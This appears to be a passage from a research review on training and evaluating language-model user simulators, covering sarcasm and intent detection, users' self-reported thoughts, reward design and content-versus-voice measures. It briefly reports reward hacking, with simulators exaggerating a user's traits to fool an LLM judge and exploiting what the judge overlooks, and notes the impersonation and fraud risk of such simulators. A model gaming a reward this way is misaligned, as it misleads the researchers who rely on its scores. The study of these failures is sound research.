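Writers tend to think their sarcasm is more obvious than it is. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues had people email each other sarcastic and serious statements, and the senders overestimated how often recipients would tell the two kinds apart. A sender hears the tone in her head as she types and finds it hard to imagine the words without it. She may therefore leave out clues that both the recipient and a judge would need.

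To measure how much readers miss, researchers have to know what the writers meant. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes intended sarcasm, as judged by the writer, from perceived sarcasm, as judged by a reader. Most older datasets rely on hashtags or strangers' opinions to label sarcasm. To build *iSarcasm*, a dataset of intended sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones from their own timelines. The users also explained why the first tweet was sarcastic and reworded it without sarcasm. After quality checks, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained.

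One of the sarcastic tweets thanks an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. Its writer explained that the author had publicly berated them, accusing them of lying about having a flight to catch. A reader who wasn't there would probably take the tweet as a compliment.

Three strangers labelled each tweet in the test set as sarcastic or not, and their majority label was compared with the writer's own. The readers' F1 score was 0.616. F1 combines precision, the share of tweets they called sarcastic that really were, with recall, the share of sarcastic tweets they caught. The best existing program scored 0.364, although such programs had reached 0.874 on older datasets. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.30, based on the share of sarcastic tweets in the whole dataset.

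Readers also seem to miss sarcasm more often than they see it where none was intended. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older dataset in which annotators had read tweets with any sarcasm hashtags removed. The annotators labelled 58% of the tweets that had carried such a hashtag as non-sarcastic, but labelled only 26 of the 1,001 other tweets as sarcastic. The 58% figure may exaggerate the problem, since people probably add the hashtag mainly when the words alone won't make the joke clear. Still, if an LLM judge also assumes sincerity by default, its errors won't cancel out, and simulated people will be more sincere than real ones.

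Later work also had writers label their own texts. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) was a competition using such texts in English and Arabic, and it attracted 60 teams. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues) then compared people with the automatic systems. Individual readers did about as well as the best systems or slightly worse, while a majority vote among readers beat the systems on every task. Some of the hardest examples needed more context.

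This suggests improving a judge by combining several independent readings of each reply and by supplying more context. HumanLM's judge already receives the post or transcript that the person was answering, which is an advantage over someone reading an isolated tweet. But it doesn't receive the person's earlier comments, so it can't determine whether a curt "Fine." is unusual for them.

### Language models as readers

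The evidence from GPT-4o suggests that language models are not especially good at detecting sarcasm. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on tweets, television dialogue and political arguments. GPT-4o had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts) of 67.8 out of 100. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned on each dataset, averaged slightly higher, at 70.4.

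Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 55.7, while a prompt about contradictions in the text raised it to 70.7. The best system, with an average of 77.7, combined several GPT-4o agents and looked up similar labelled examples. On tweets, looking up examples accounted for about six points of its score.

Today's judges are considerably stronger than GPT-4o and probably do better. But the four benchmarks don't include *iSarcasm*, so even a high score on them wouldn't show that a model recognises what writers intended.

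To assign a matching reward, a judge has to rate how well two replies match, which takes more than spotting sarcasm. Before training their dialogue models, Gandhi and colleagues compared three possible judges with human ratings of 50 samples. The best was Claude Opus 4.5, after extensive work on the prompts. Its ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and for completeness of information, but at 0.34 for intent and 0.35 for style, the two qualities that matter most to the argument against imitation.

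By a rough calculation, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings would still move training in the right direction, but only about a third as strongly as a perfect judge. Suppose the judge picks the best of four replies, and both its scores and people's ratings are normally distributed. People would rate a perfect judge's pick about 1.03 standard deviations above the average reply, and this judge's pick about 0.35 above it.

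The figure of 0.34 comes from 50 samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, so judging intent may not be much harder than judging similarity of meaning. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how well people agreed with each other. If two people's ratings of intent correlate at only 0.4, a judge at 0.34 is nearly as good as a person. The raters also hadn't written the replies, so their ratings reflect the intent that readers perceive.

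A better check is to ask the person who wrote the reply. Participants in HumanLM's live study described the states behind their own replies, and comparing those descriptions with the judge's key points would directly test whether intent can be read back from the text.

### What users say they were thinking

The largest test so far uses conversations with chatbots. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online. Each person chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of twenty models. Participants could write down their reason for sending each message and their reaction to each of the assistant's replies. The assistant never saw these notes. The dataset contains 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations.

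Three frontier models then tried to guess the notes. To guess a reason, a model read the conversation up to and including the user's message. To guess a reaction, it also read the user's next message if there was one. An LLM judge scored each guess against the user's note from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. In a separate experiment, the models predicted the user's next message with and without the notes, and a judge scored each prediction's similarity to the real message out of 100.

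| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing reasons (1–5) | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Guessing reactions (1–5) | 2.36 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| Next message, from the conversation only (0–100) | 21.4 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| Next message, with the user's notes (0–100) | 27.4 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 30.6 |

Because the scale starts at 1, an average of 2.93 is slightly less than halfway up. The reactions were harder to guess, even though the models could usually read the user's next message. In one conversation, an assistant suggested a quick meal before the gym, and the user replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 guessed that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user's note praised the answer as very detailed and organised.

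Some low scores reflect disagreement about what counts as a reason. A student who was struggling to find time for university, work and hobbies told the assistant that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude guessed that the student wanted advice on interruptions. The student wrote in their note that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another huge problem. The judge gave the guess 1 out of 5, although both explanations can be true.

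The results for dissatisfaction are harder to explain away. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of it in users' notes but only 450 in their messages, so a reader who had only the messages would miss more than half.

The task of HumanLM's judge is easier in one respect, because it only has to find the states that a reply expresses. If a user is annoyed but hides it completely, a simulated reply that hides it too is a good match. People also usually comment on a policy to give an opinion, while many messages to a chatbot ask for something. I therefore expect the gap between thoughts and words to be smaller for comments, but nobody seems to have collected the notes on commenters' thoughts that would show this.

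All three models predicted what users would write better when they were given the users' thoughts. One user had asked for activities in Paris and received a long five-day itinerary, along with questions about dates and budget. From the conversation alone, the models mostly predicted that the user would answer those questions or add details about the trip. When they were also given the user's note that the answer contained too much data, all three predicted a request for a shorter list. The user actually asked for the top three things to do.

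But a simulator also has to predict which thoughts a person will keep private. Another user, who was learning the piano, privately noted that an answer had too many bullet points. Given that note, Gemini predicted a complaint about formatting, but the user never made one. The predictions made without the notes were closer to what the user actually wrote.

The gain from 21.6 to 30.6 may be slightly inflated. Participants could add notes at any time, even after the conversation, so some "reactions" may reflect a next message they had already written. The dataset records when participants wrote each note, so researchers could check this.

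### Training on users' own reports

Phan and colleagues used these notes to train MIMESIS. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, first on 21.2 million examples of people's messages without accompanying thoughts, and then on the 2,155 *ThoughtTrace* conversations. In this second stage, the models learned to write a private reasoning trace, based on the user's reasons and reactions, followed by the message the user actually sent. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 23 existing simulation tasks and a new one.

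The new task also comes from *ThoughtTrace*. GPT-5.6 searched the conversations for behaviour that makes life difficult for an assistant, and sorted it into 13 kinds. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user hadn't mentioned. Others include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress and refusing to answer its questions. In training, the simulator plays a customer who behaves in one of these ways, or in none of them, and a judge computes the reward

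$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ measures whether the customer shows the behaviour, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable point, $n$ how natural the conversation is, and $c$ how well it fits the facts of the case. A customer who shows the behaviour clearly ($e = 1$) but too early ($p = 0.4$), in an otherwise perfect conversation, earns 0.82. The reward halves if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out, as the 9B model did in 41% of its first attempts.

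This task avoids having to read intent back from text. The designers assign the behaviour, so the judge knows what the customer is supposed to be doing and only has to check whether it happens. With everything else identical, MIMESIS scored 80.2 with the task and 73.9 without it on a measure of how closely simulated customers match real ones in τ-bench.

The evidence for training on the users' notes is less direct. Phan and colleagues compared several versions of the 9B model on a task called MISTAKES.

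| Training | Accuracy | Median words before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 540 |
| Fine-tuning on people's messages | 25.7 | 56 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 1 |
| MIMESIS, including users' notes | 63.0 | 583 |

After fine-tuning on messages alone, the model almost stopped reasoning before it answered, and its accuracy fell sharply. Training on the notes restored both the reasoning and the accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT does poorly on Humanual partly because the model replies without first reasoning about what the person thinks.

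It doesn't show that the model learned how users think. The notes in the published examples are mostly a sentence or two long, whereas MIMESIS writes a median of 583 words, much like the original model's 540. The training on notes also took only 45 minutes, at a learning rate 300 times lower than in the first stage, so it may mostly have restored the original model's way of reasoning. To find out whether real reports matter, Phan and colleagues would have to replace them with thoughts invented by a model and compare the results, which none of their ablations does.

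### Thoughts that a model writes afterwards

Invented thoughts are much easier to obtain, and most simulators with latent states use them. In *Thinking Alignment of Scenario-Oriented User Simulation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' inner reasoning for 51,000 conversations and trained simulators on it. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 238,636 latent states for their simulators with private verdicts. Each state contains a first-person thought, a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5, and labels such as whether the user is criticising the assistant.

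Gemini read the user's reply before writing each state, but it was still an outside reader. In an example from Naous and colleagues, one supposedly internal thought begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", which is how an observer would put it.

Gemini labelled 1.26% of users' reactions as praise, a label meant for expressed gratitude or satisfaction. In *ThoughtTrace*, 72.2% of the reactions that users reported were clearly positive. Part of this difference comes from asking people for their reactions, and the two groups used different assistants. Still, most satisfied users apparently carry on with the task without saying so. Gemini's separate ratings can record this unspoken satisfaction, but only as a guess.

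A simulator can learn something about real people's opinions from these guesses, even though no real person reported the guessed states. Naous and colleagues tested their simulators on 909 conversations that users had rated themselves. The trained simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only prompted to act as users.

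Simple states may be more useful than elaborate ones. When the 12-billion-parameter simulator learned only the ratings, its F1 for matching real users' criticism of the assistant was 76.4, compared with 74.4 with no latent states and 71.2 with only the written thoughts. The thoughts did make users' exact words easier to predict, with a perplexity of 3.29 for thoughts alone and 3.63 for ratings alone. Ratings may have worked better for criticism because Gemini can infer a rating more accurately than a full train of thought, which has more room for invented details.

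### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking users directly about their intent assumes that they can report it correctly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They didn't mention position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

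Jin and colleagues accept this limit and describe their data as thoughts "as reported" rather than "as occurred". They add that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions or more extreme opinions, because these are easier to write down. Their instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts.

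One of their examples shows how what a user reports can conflict with what they do. A user asked for a three-day exercise plan and received one with a long section on nutrition, including a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories. The user's note complained that they hadn't asked for nutrition advice, but their next message asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories. Gemini had guessed that the user was satisfied with the plan and the calorie target, and the judge scored that guess 1 out of 5. The note may be accurate, since someone can resent advice and then use it, but Gemini's guess was arguably a better basis for predicting what this user would do next.

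The objection is weaker for intent than for causes. A commenter may not know why she was sarcastic about a policy, and might blame its cost when the real reason was a bad morning. She is much less likely to be wrong about whether she meant "promising" sincerely. Grice defines what she meant in terms of the effect she intended, and she is usually the best authority on that. The labels in *iSarcasm* report intent, so they are probably more reliable than the reasons in *ThoughtTrace*, which mix what users wanted with why they wanted it.

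### When perceived intent is enough

Defenders of state alignment can reply that a simulator may need only the intent that readers would perceive. People in a comment thread respond to what they think the commenter meant, so a simulation of the thread should reproduce that perceived meaning. Oprea and Magdy make a similar distinction, saying that studying people's opinions requires knowing the writer's intention, while detecting hate speech also requires knowing how different audiences might interpret a post.

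This helps with some uses but not with the policymaker's, because she wants to know what constituents think. It also raises the question of whose perception counts. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled for sarcasm. Annotators from different countries disagreed more than annotators from the same country. An LLM judge also has its own tendencies in how it interprets text.

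The reply also works better for a single comment than for a person. Suppose a commenter mocks a new bus lane so drily that nearly everyone takes her comment as praise. A judge that makes the same mistake will reward a simulator for praising the bus lane, and for that one comment the simulation will look right to other readers. But if the council then proposes a second bus lane, the real commenter may object openly while her simulated version will probably welcome it, so that even the perceived intent no longer matches. A judge given her earlier complaints about the council would be more likely to detect the mockery in the first comment.

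## Saying what the person said versus sounding like the person

A simulated reply can get a person's opinion right without sounding like her, and vice versa. The simulated commenter who welcomes the second bus lane might write exactly like the real commenter, in lower case and with her favourite words, even though the real commenter would object to the lane. Another simulator might object, as she would, but in three polished paragraphs. Several groups have now measured both content and voice on the same replies.

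### Choosing one reply out of twenty

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum. The models imitated particular users or, on Bluesky, clusters of similar accounts. To measure voice, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones, with 50% accuracy being no better than chance. To measure content, they used the embedding similarity between each generated reply and the one the user wrote.

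When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding some of the user's earlier replies and related posts to the prompt, and fine-tuning some of the models, lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly ten points. But the generated replies also became less similar to the real ones.

Pagan and colleagues then had each model, using its best setup, write twenty replies to every post, and used two methods to pick one reply each. One method picked the reply closest to the real one. The other used a second classifier, based on features such as word length and sentiment, to pick the reply that looked most human. The table gives the median similarity between the picked replies and the real ones.

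| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the user only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best setup, no selection | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Best setup, closest to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best setup, most human-looking | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

(The row without selection comes from a separate comparison, with slightly lower scores for the description alone.)

Picking the most human-looking reply typically lowered the first classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, while picking the closest reply often made little difference. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accurate content are "competing goals" for current models.

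Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, that among replies from the same model, a reply's closeness in content to the real one is nearly unrelated to how human it looks. The two methods picked the same reply in about 5 to 10% of cases. With twenty replies to choose from, they would agree 5% of the time if the two qualities were unrelated, and less often if the qualities conflicted. Picking for one quality therefore mostly means giving up the chance to pick for the other. The table fits this, since the most human-looking replies are about as close to the real ones as unselected replies are.

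If the two qualities are independent and normally distributed, the reply that scores highest out of twenty on one measure will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and at the mean on the other. Picking the reply with the highest total would give an average of about 1.32 standard deviations above the mean on each.

The better evidence for a conflict is that similarity dropped when the models received examples of the user's writing, though this may partly reflect how similarity was measured. Embeddings capture a text's topic much better than its position, so a reply that restates the subject of the post can score well whichever side it takes. Real users' offhand replies often don't restate the subject, so a model that learns to write like them no longer gets that boost to its score.

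A simulator in use can't pick the candidate closest to the person's real reply, because it doesn't have that reply. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) instead had a base model write several candidates and an assistant model pick the one that best fit the conversation, without rewriting it. The base model therefore supplies the voice, while the assistant has some control over the content. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

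### Emotional tone gives the models away

With the improved setups, hashtags and emojis became less useful for identifying the models' replies on X. Toxicity, a score for how hostile or abusive a reply is, became relatively more useful on X and Reddit. Words for positive emotion still separated some models from people on Bluesky and X, as did words for negative emotion on Reddit. These results resemble Wu and colleagues' worry about a simulator that gets the emojis right and the attitude wrong. But toxicity may have gained importance only because the easier clues had weakened, and a comparison of all users' replies can't show whether a model got one person's feelings wrong.

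Human readers were less accurate than these classifiers, although they had a different task. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated. The participants identified the real one 61% of the time. When the researchers asked the most successful participants how they had recognised the generated discussions, nearly half mentioned tone, a category that covers missing sarcasm, irony and humour. These participants may not have been especially perceptive. Each person judged about six pairs, so if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right, about a quarter of them, or 50 people, would have got at least five out of six. The successful group had 58 people.

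### Rewarding replies that could pass as the person's own

A reward can also ask whether a reply could pass as the person's own instead of whether it matches what the person wrote. In their study of Turing rewards, Wang and colleagues show an LLM judge a user's past messages, the current conversation and two replies, one real and one generated. The judge rates from 1 to 7 which of them the user wrote, where 1 means certainly the real reply, 4 means that it can't tell, and 7 means certainly the generated one. If the rating is $s$, the reward is

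$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Ratings of 2, 4, 5 and 7 give rewards of 0.17, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67. The cap at 5 removes any incentive for a simulator to seem much more like the user than the user's own comments do. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of exaggeration in early experiments and regard it as a sign of reward hacking. For example, if a commenter uses an angry emoji in half of her comments, a simulator might convince a judge by using one in every comment.

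The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it responds to something in the conversation, whether its goal is plausible for this user, and whether its style fits. It adds up each reply's scores, subtracts penalties for faults such as sounding like a chatbot, and converts the difference between the two replies' totals into a rating. If the real reply scores 2.6 and the generated one 2.2, the rating is 3 and the reward 0.33. The judge never checks whether the two replies agree, so a generated reply can take the opposite side from the real one and still score well if the user might plausibly have taken that side.

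Wang and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, as HumanLM did, and fine-tuned it on real replies with model-written reasoning traces. They then continued training with either the Turing reward, the likelihood of the real reply, or a version of HumanLM's similarity reward. In the human study, 360 people read a user's history and tried to pick the real reply from a pair. The table shows how often they picked the model's reply instead.

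| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points. On chat, the Turing reward's lead over the other two methods is statistically significant. On Reddit, the Turing reward clearly beats SFT but does not clearly beat the similarity reward.

A higher percentage isn't always better here, because people would pick a perfect copy of the user half of the time. At 57%, they found the model's replies more convincing than the user's own, which the cap was meant to discourage. If the goal is to be indistinguishable from the user, the similarity reward did better than the Turing reward on chat and about equally well on Reddit. SFT fell clearly short only on Reddit.

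Training with the Turing reward didn't lower similarity to the real reply. On a third dataset, which none of the models had trained on, the similarity score was 31.9 out of 100 with the Turing reward, 31.3 with the similarity reward and 17.9 with SFT alone. Scores with the two rewards were also about the same on chat and Reddit, but they had little room to fall there, since one version of the Turing-reward model scored only 4.7 on chat and 3.3 on Reddit.

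Other results from the same study show more directly that a simulator can match a person's content without matching their voice, or the reverse. GPT-5's wordy Reddit replies scored high on similarity, but the judge identified them easily. A simulator that received only a short summary of the user, without any past messages, was about as convincing as the full version but scored lower on similarity, so a summary is apparently enough to sound like someone but not to predict what they will say.

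The reward depends on the judge, so the simulator may learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to pass for a particular person is also well suited to impersonation and fraud. They trained only one size of model.

Gul and colleagues found that relying on an LLM judge made simulators easier to detect. They trained simulators to hold natural conversations while conveying everything in a task description. Without any reward for naturalness, 42.0% of conversations passed as human with at least one of their three detectors. Rewards from an LLM judge reduced this to 14.0% when the judge rated single conversations, and to 24.5% when it compared them with real ones, much as Wang and colleagues' judge does. Using a small detector instead, retrained every 25 steps to keep up with changes in the simulator, raised the pass rate to 71.8%. A simulator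 that convinces an LLM judge, or even people, may therefore still be easy for a detector to identify, and Wang and colleagues didn't test for this.

Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, is also evidence that a model can convey more of the content without sounding less natural. Compared with the supervised fine-tuned model it was trained from, it conveyed more of the task (88.0% against 76.0%) and passed as natural slightly more often (71.8% against 68.2%). However, its average score on the strictest of the three detectors fell from 25.3 to 9.4, so it may have lost some naturalness.

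### Why three studies disagree about likelihood training

SFT ranks last on HumanLM's benchmark. Gandhi and colleagues found that likelihood training did better than training on a judge's reward, while in Wang and colleagues' study a form of likelihood training did worse than both judge-based rewards. The experiments differ in many ways, so these results may not contradict each other.

| | Wu and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
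|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 8B | 3B | 8B |
| Judge in training | GPT-5-mini | A 3B model | A 397B model |
| Speakers | Individuals with profiles | Anyone in an everyday dialogue | Individuals with past messages |
| Likelihood training | SFT, with or without reasoning | SFT, or likelihood with reasoning | SFT with reasoning, then likelihood as a reward |
| Main measure | Judge's match with the real reply | Log-probability of the real reply | Judge's guess at which reply is real |
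| Best method | Rewarding states and replies | Likelihood with reasoning | Turing reward |

In all three studies, the winning method trains on something close to the main measure, which is the likelihood of real replies in one study and a judge's score in the other two. Each method should therefore do well on its own study's test. On this reading, the results are compatible, because likelihood training is best at making real replies probable, HumanLM at covering their key points, and the Turing reward at convincing a judge.

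Wu and colleagues' main complaint about SFT is that it gets a person's opinions wrong, but no human study has tested this. Their own study asked participants which reply was most like the one they had written, but it did not include SFT. Gandhi and colleagues asked which reply was more natural and appropriate, and Wang and colleagues asked which one a particular user had written. SFT came fairly close to real replies in both of these studies, with 47.25% in Gandhi and colleagues' and 49% and 41% in Wang and colleagues', but both mainly tested whether a reply sounded right.

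A weak judge probably explains why Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models never beat a real reply. Wang and colleagues also rewarded their model using a judge's score for matching the real reply, yet people picked that model's replies about half of the time. Their judge was over a hundred times larger, and its scoring rule penalised unsupported additions. Training also started from an SFT model and penalised replies of the wrong length. Any of these differences could have prevented the long monologues that Gandhi and colleagues saw, so similarity rewards don't inevitably cause this collapse.

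Wang and colleagues' likelihood baseline leaves out half of the original method. Gandhi and colleagues trained their model both to reason in helpful ways and to write the real reply after that reasoning. Wang and colleagues dropped the second part because training was more stable without it. This stage therefore trained their model to reason in ways that make the real reply more likely, but didn't directly train it to write that reply. The baseline scored lower than the other two rewards with the LLM judge, so they left it out of the human study.

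The SFT model was also trained on less data than the models trained with rewards. It was trained on 3,272 chat examples and 4,264 from Reddit, and the models with rewards were then trained on 4,174 and 4,737 more. Those extra examples may explain some of the advantage over SFT. A fairer baseline would have continued SFT on the same extra data.

It also matters how much people know about the speaker. If they have only the dialogue, any sensible reply can win, but if they have read the user's history, they can reject a sensible reply because this user wouldn't write it. This could explain why SFT did worse on Reddit than in Gandhi and colleagues' study, but not why it did so well on chat, where people also saw the user's history. Model size is less likely to be the reason, because Naous and colleagues' successful SFT simulator also has 8 billion parameters.

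### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would train every method from the same starting model on the same examples, and include the complete version of likelihood training. It would also give every simulator the same description of each person. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues left the simulator unchanged and rewrote only the descriptions, using feedback on how the simulated conversations differed from the real ones. After ten rounds, a judge's score for fidelity rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Some of that gain may come from hints about what the user said, since the descriptions were based on the conversations the simulator had to reproduce. Even so, differences between descriptions could easily hide differences between training methods.

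The comparison would then score stance, manner and indistinguishability separately. Suppose the commenter, who usually writes short comments in lower case, really wrote "well, what a promising start".

| Simulated reply | Same stance? | Same manner? | Could pass as hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad idea", with an angry emoji | Yes | No | Yes |
| "finally, some good news", sincerely | No | No | Yes |
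| "One can only marvel at so auspicious a beginning.", sarcastically | Yes | Yes | No |
| "oh good, another winner", sarcastically | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A policymaker could use the third reply but not the second, while someone testing whether a forum's moderators can spot fake accounts might prefer the second. One overall score would hide this difference. In *HumanLLM*, an unrelated project with a similar name, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that overall scores do not distinguish accurate simulation from socially desirable behaviour.

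The commenter is the best judge of whether a simulated reply matches her stance and manner, because she knows what she meant. But she can't judge whether it could pass as hers, because she would recognise the reply she wrote. Testing that requires people who have read her earlier comments, as well as a detector that the researchers retrain for each simulator.

Researchers can also measure voice without a judge. *PersonaFactory* (2026) compares style using an embedding meant to ignore content, and compares content using a different one. Such measures work better for some people than for others. In *Back in Style* (2026), simulated users with conspicuous habits, such as an anxious one, were the easiest to tell apart. A "busy multitasker", whose style is defined mostly by what it lacks, was recognised only at chance level, whichever model simulated it. A commenter with a plain style could be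 just as hard to recognise, and a simulator might pass as her just by writing blandly.

Averages for each measure also don't show how often a simulator succeeds on all of them at once. Suppose two simulators both get the stance right in 60% of replies and could pass as the person in 60%. One might do both in the same 60% of replies, and the other in as few as 20%. Gul and colleagues therefore count the conversations that meet all their requirements. UserLM-2.0 met them all in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator other groups had released and 80.2% for real users.

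The comparison should also allow for variety in what people say. If each simulator wrote ten replies to the same post, researchers could estimate how likely it was to object or be sarcastic, then use a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against what the person did. If the real commenter is sarcastic 60% of the time, a simulator that is sarcastic in six replies out of ten would then no longer score worse than one that is always sarcastic.

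Kang, Wright and colleagues use a measure called MAUVE, which compares the whole set of generated replies with a set of real ones. It falls if the model never writes some kinds of reply that people write, or often writes kinds that they don't. MAUVE would catch a simulator with too little variety, but it can't replace the other scores. Assigning every simulated reply to the wrong person would leave it unchanged, even though supporters of the bus lane would now be objecting to the lane.
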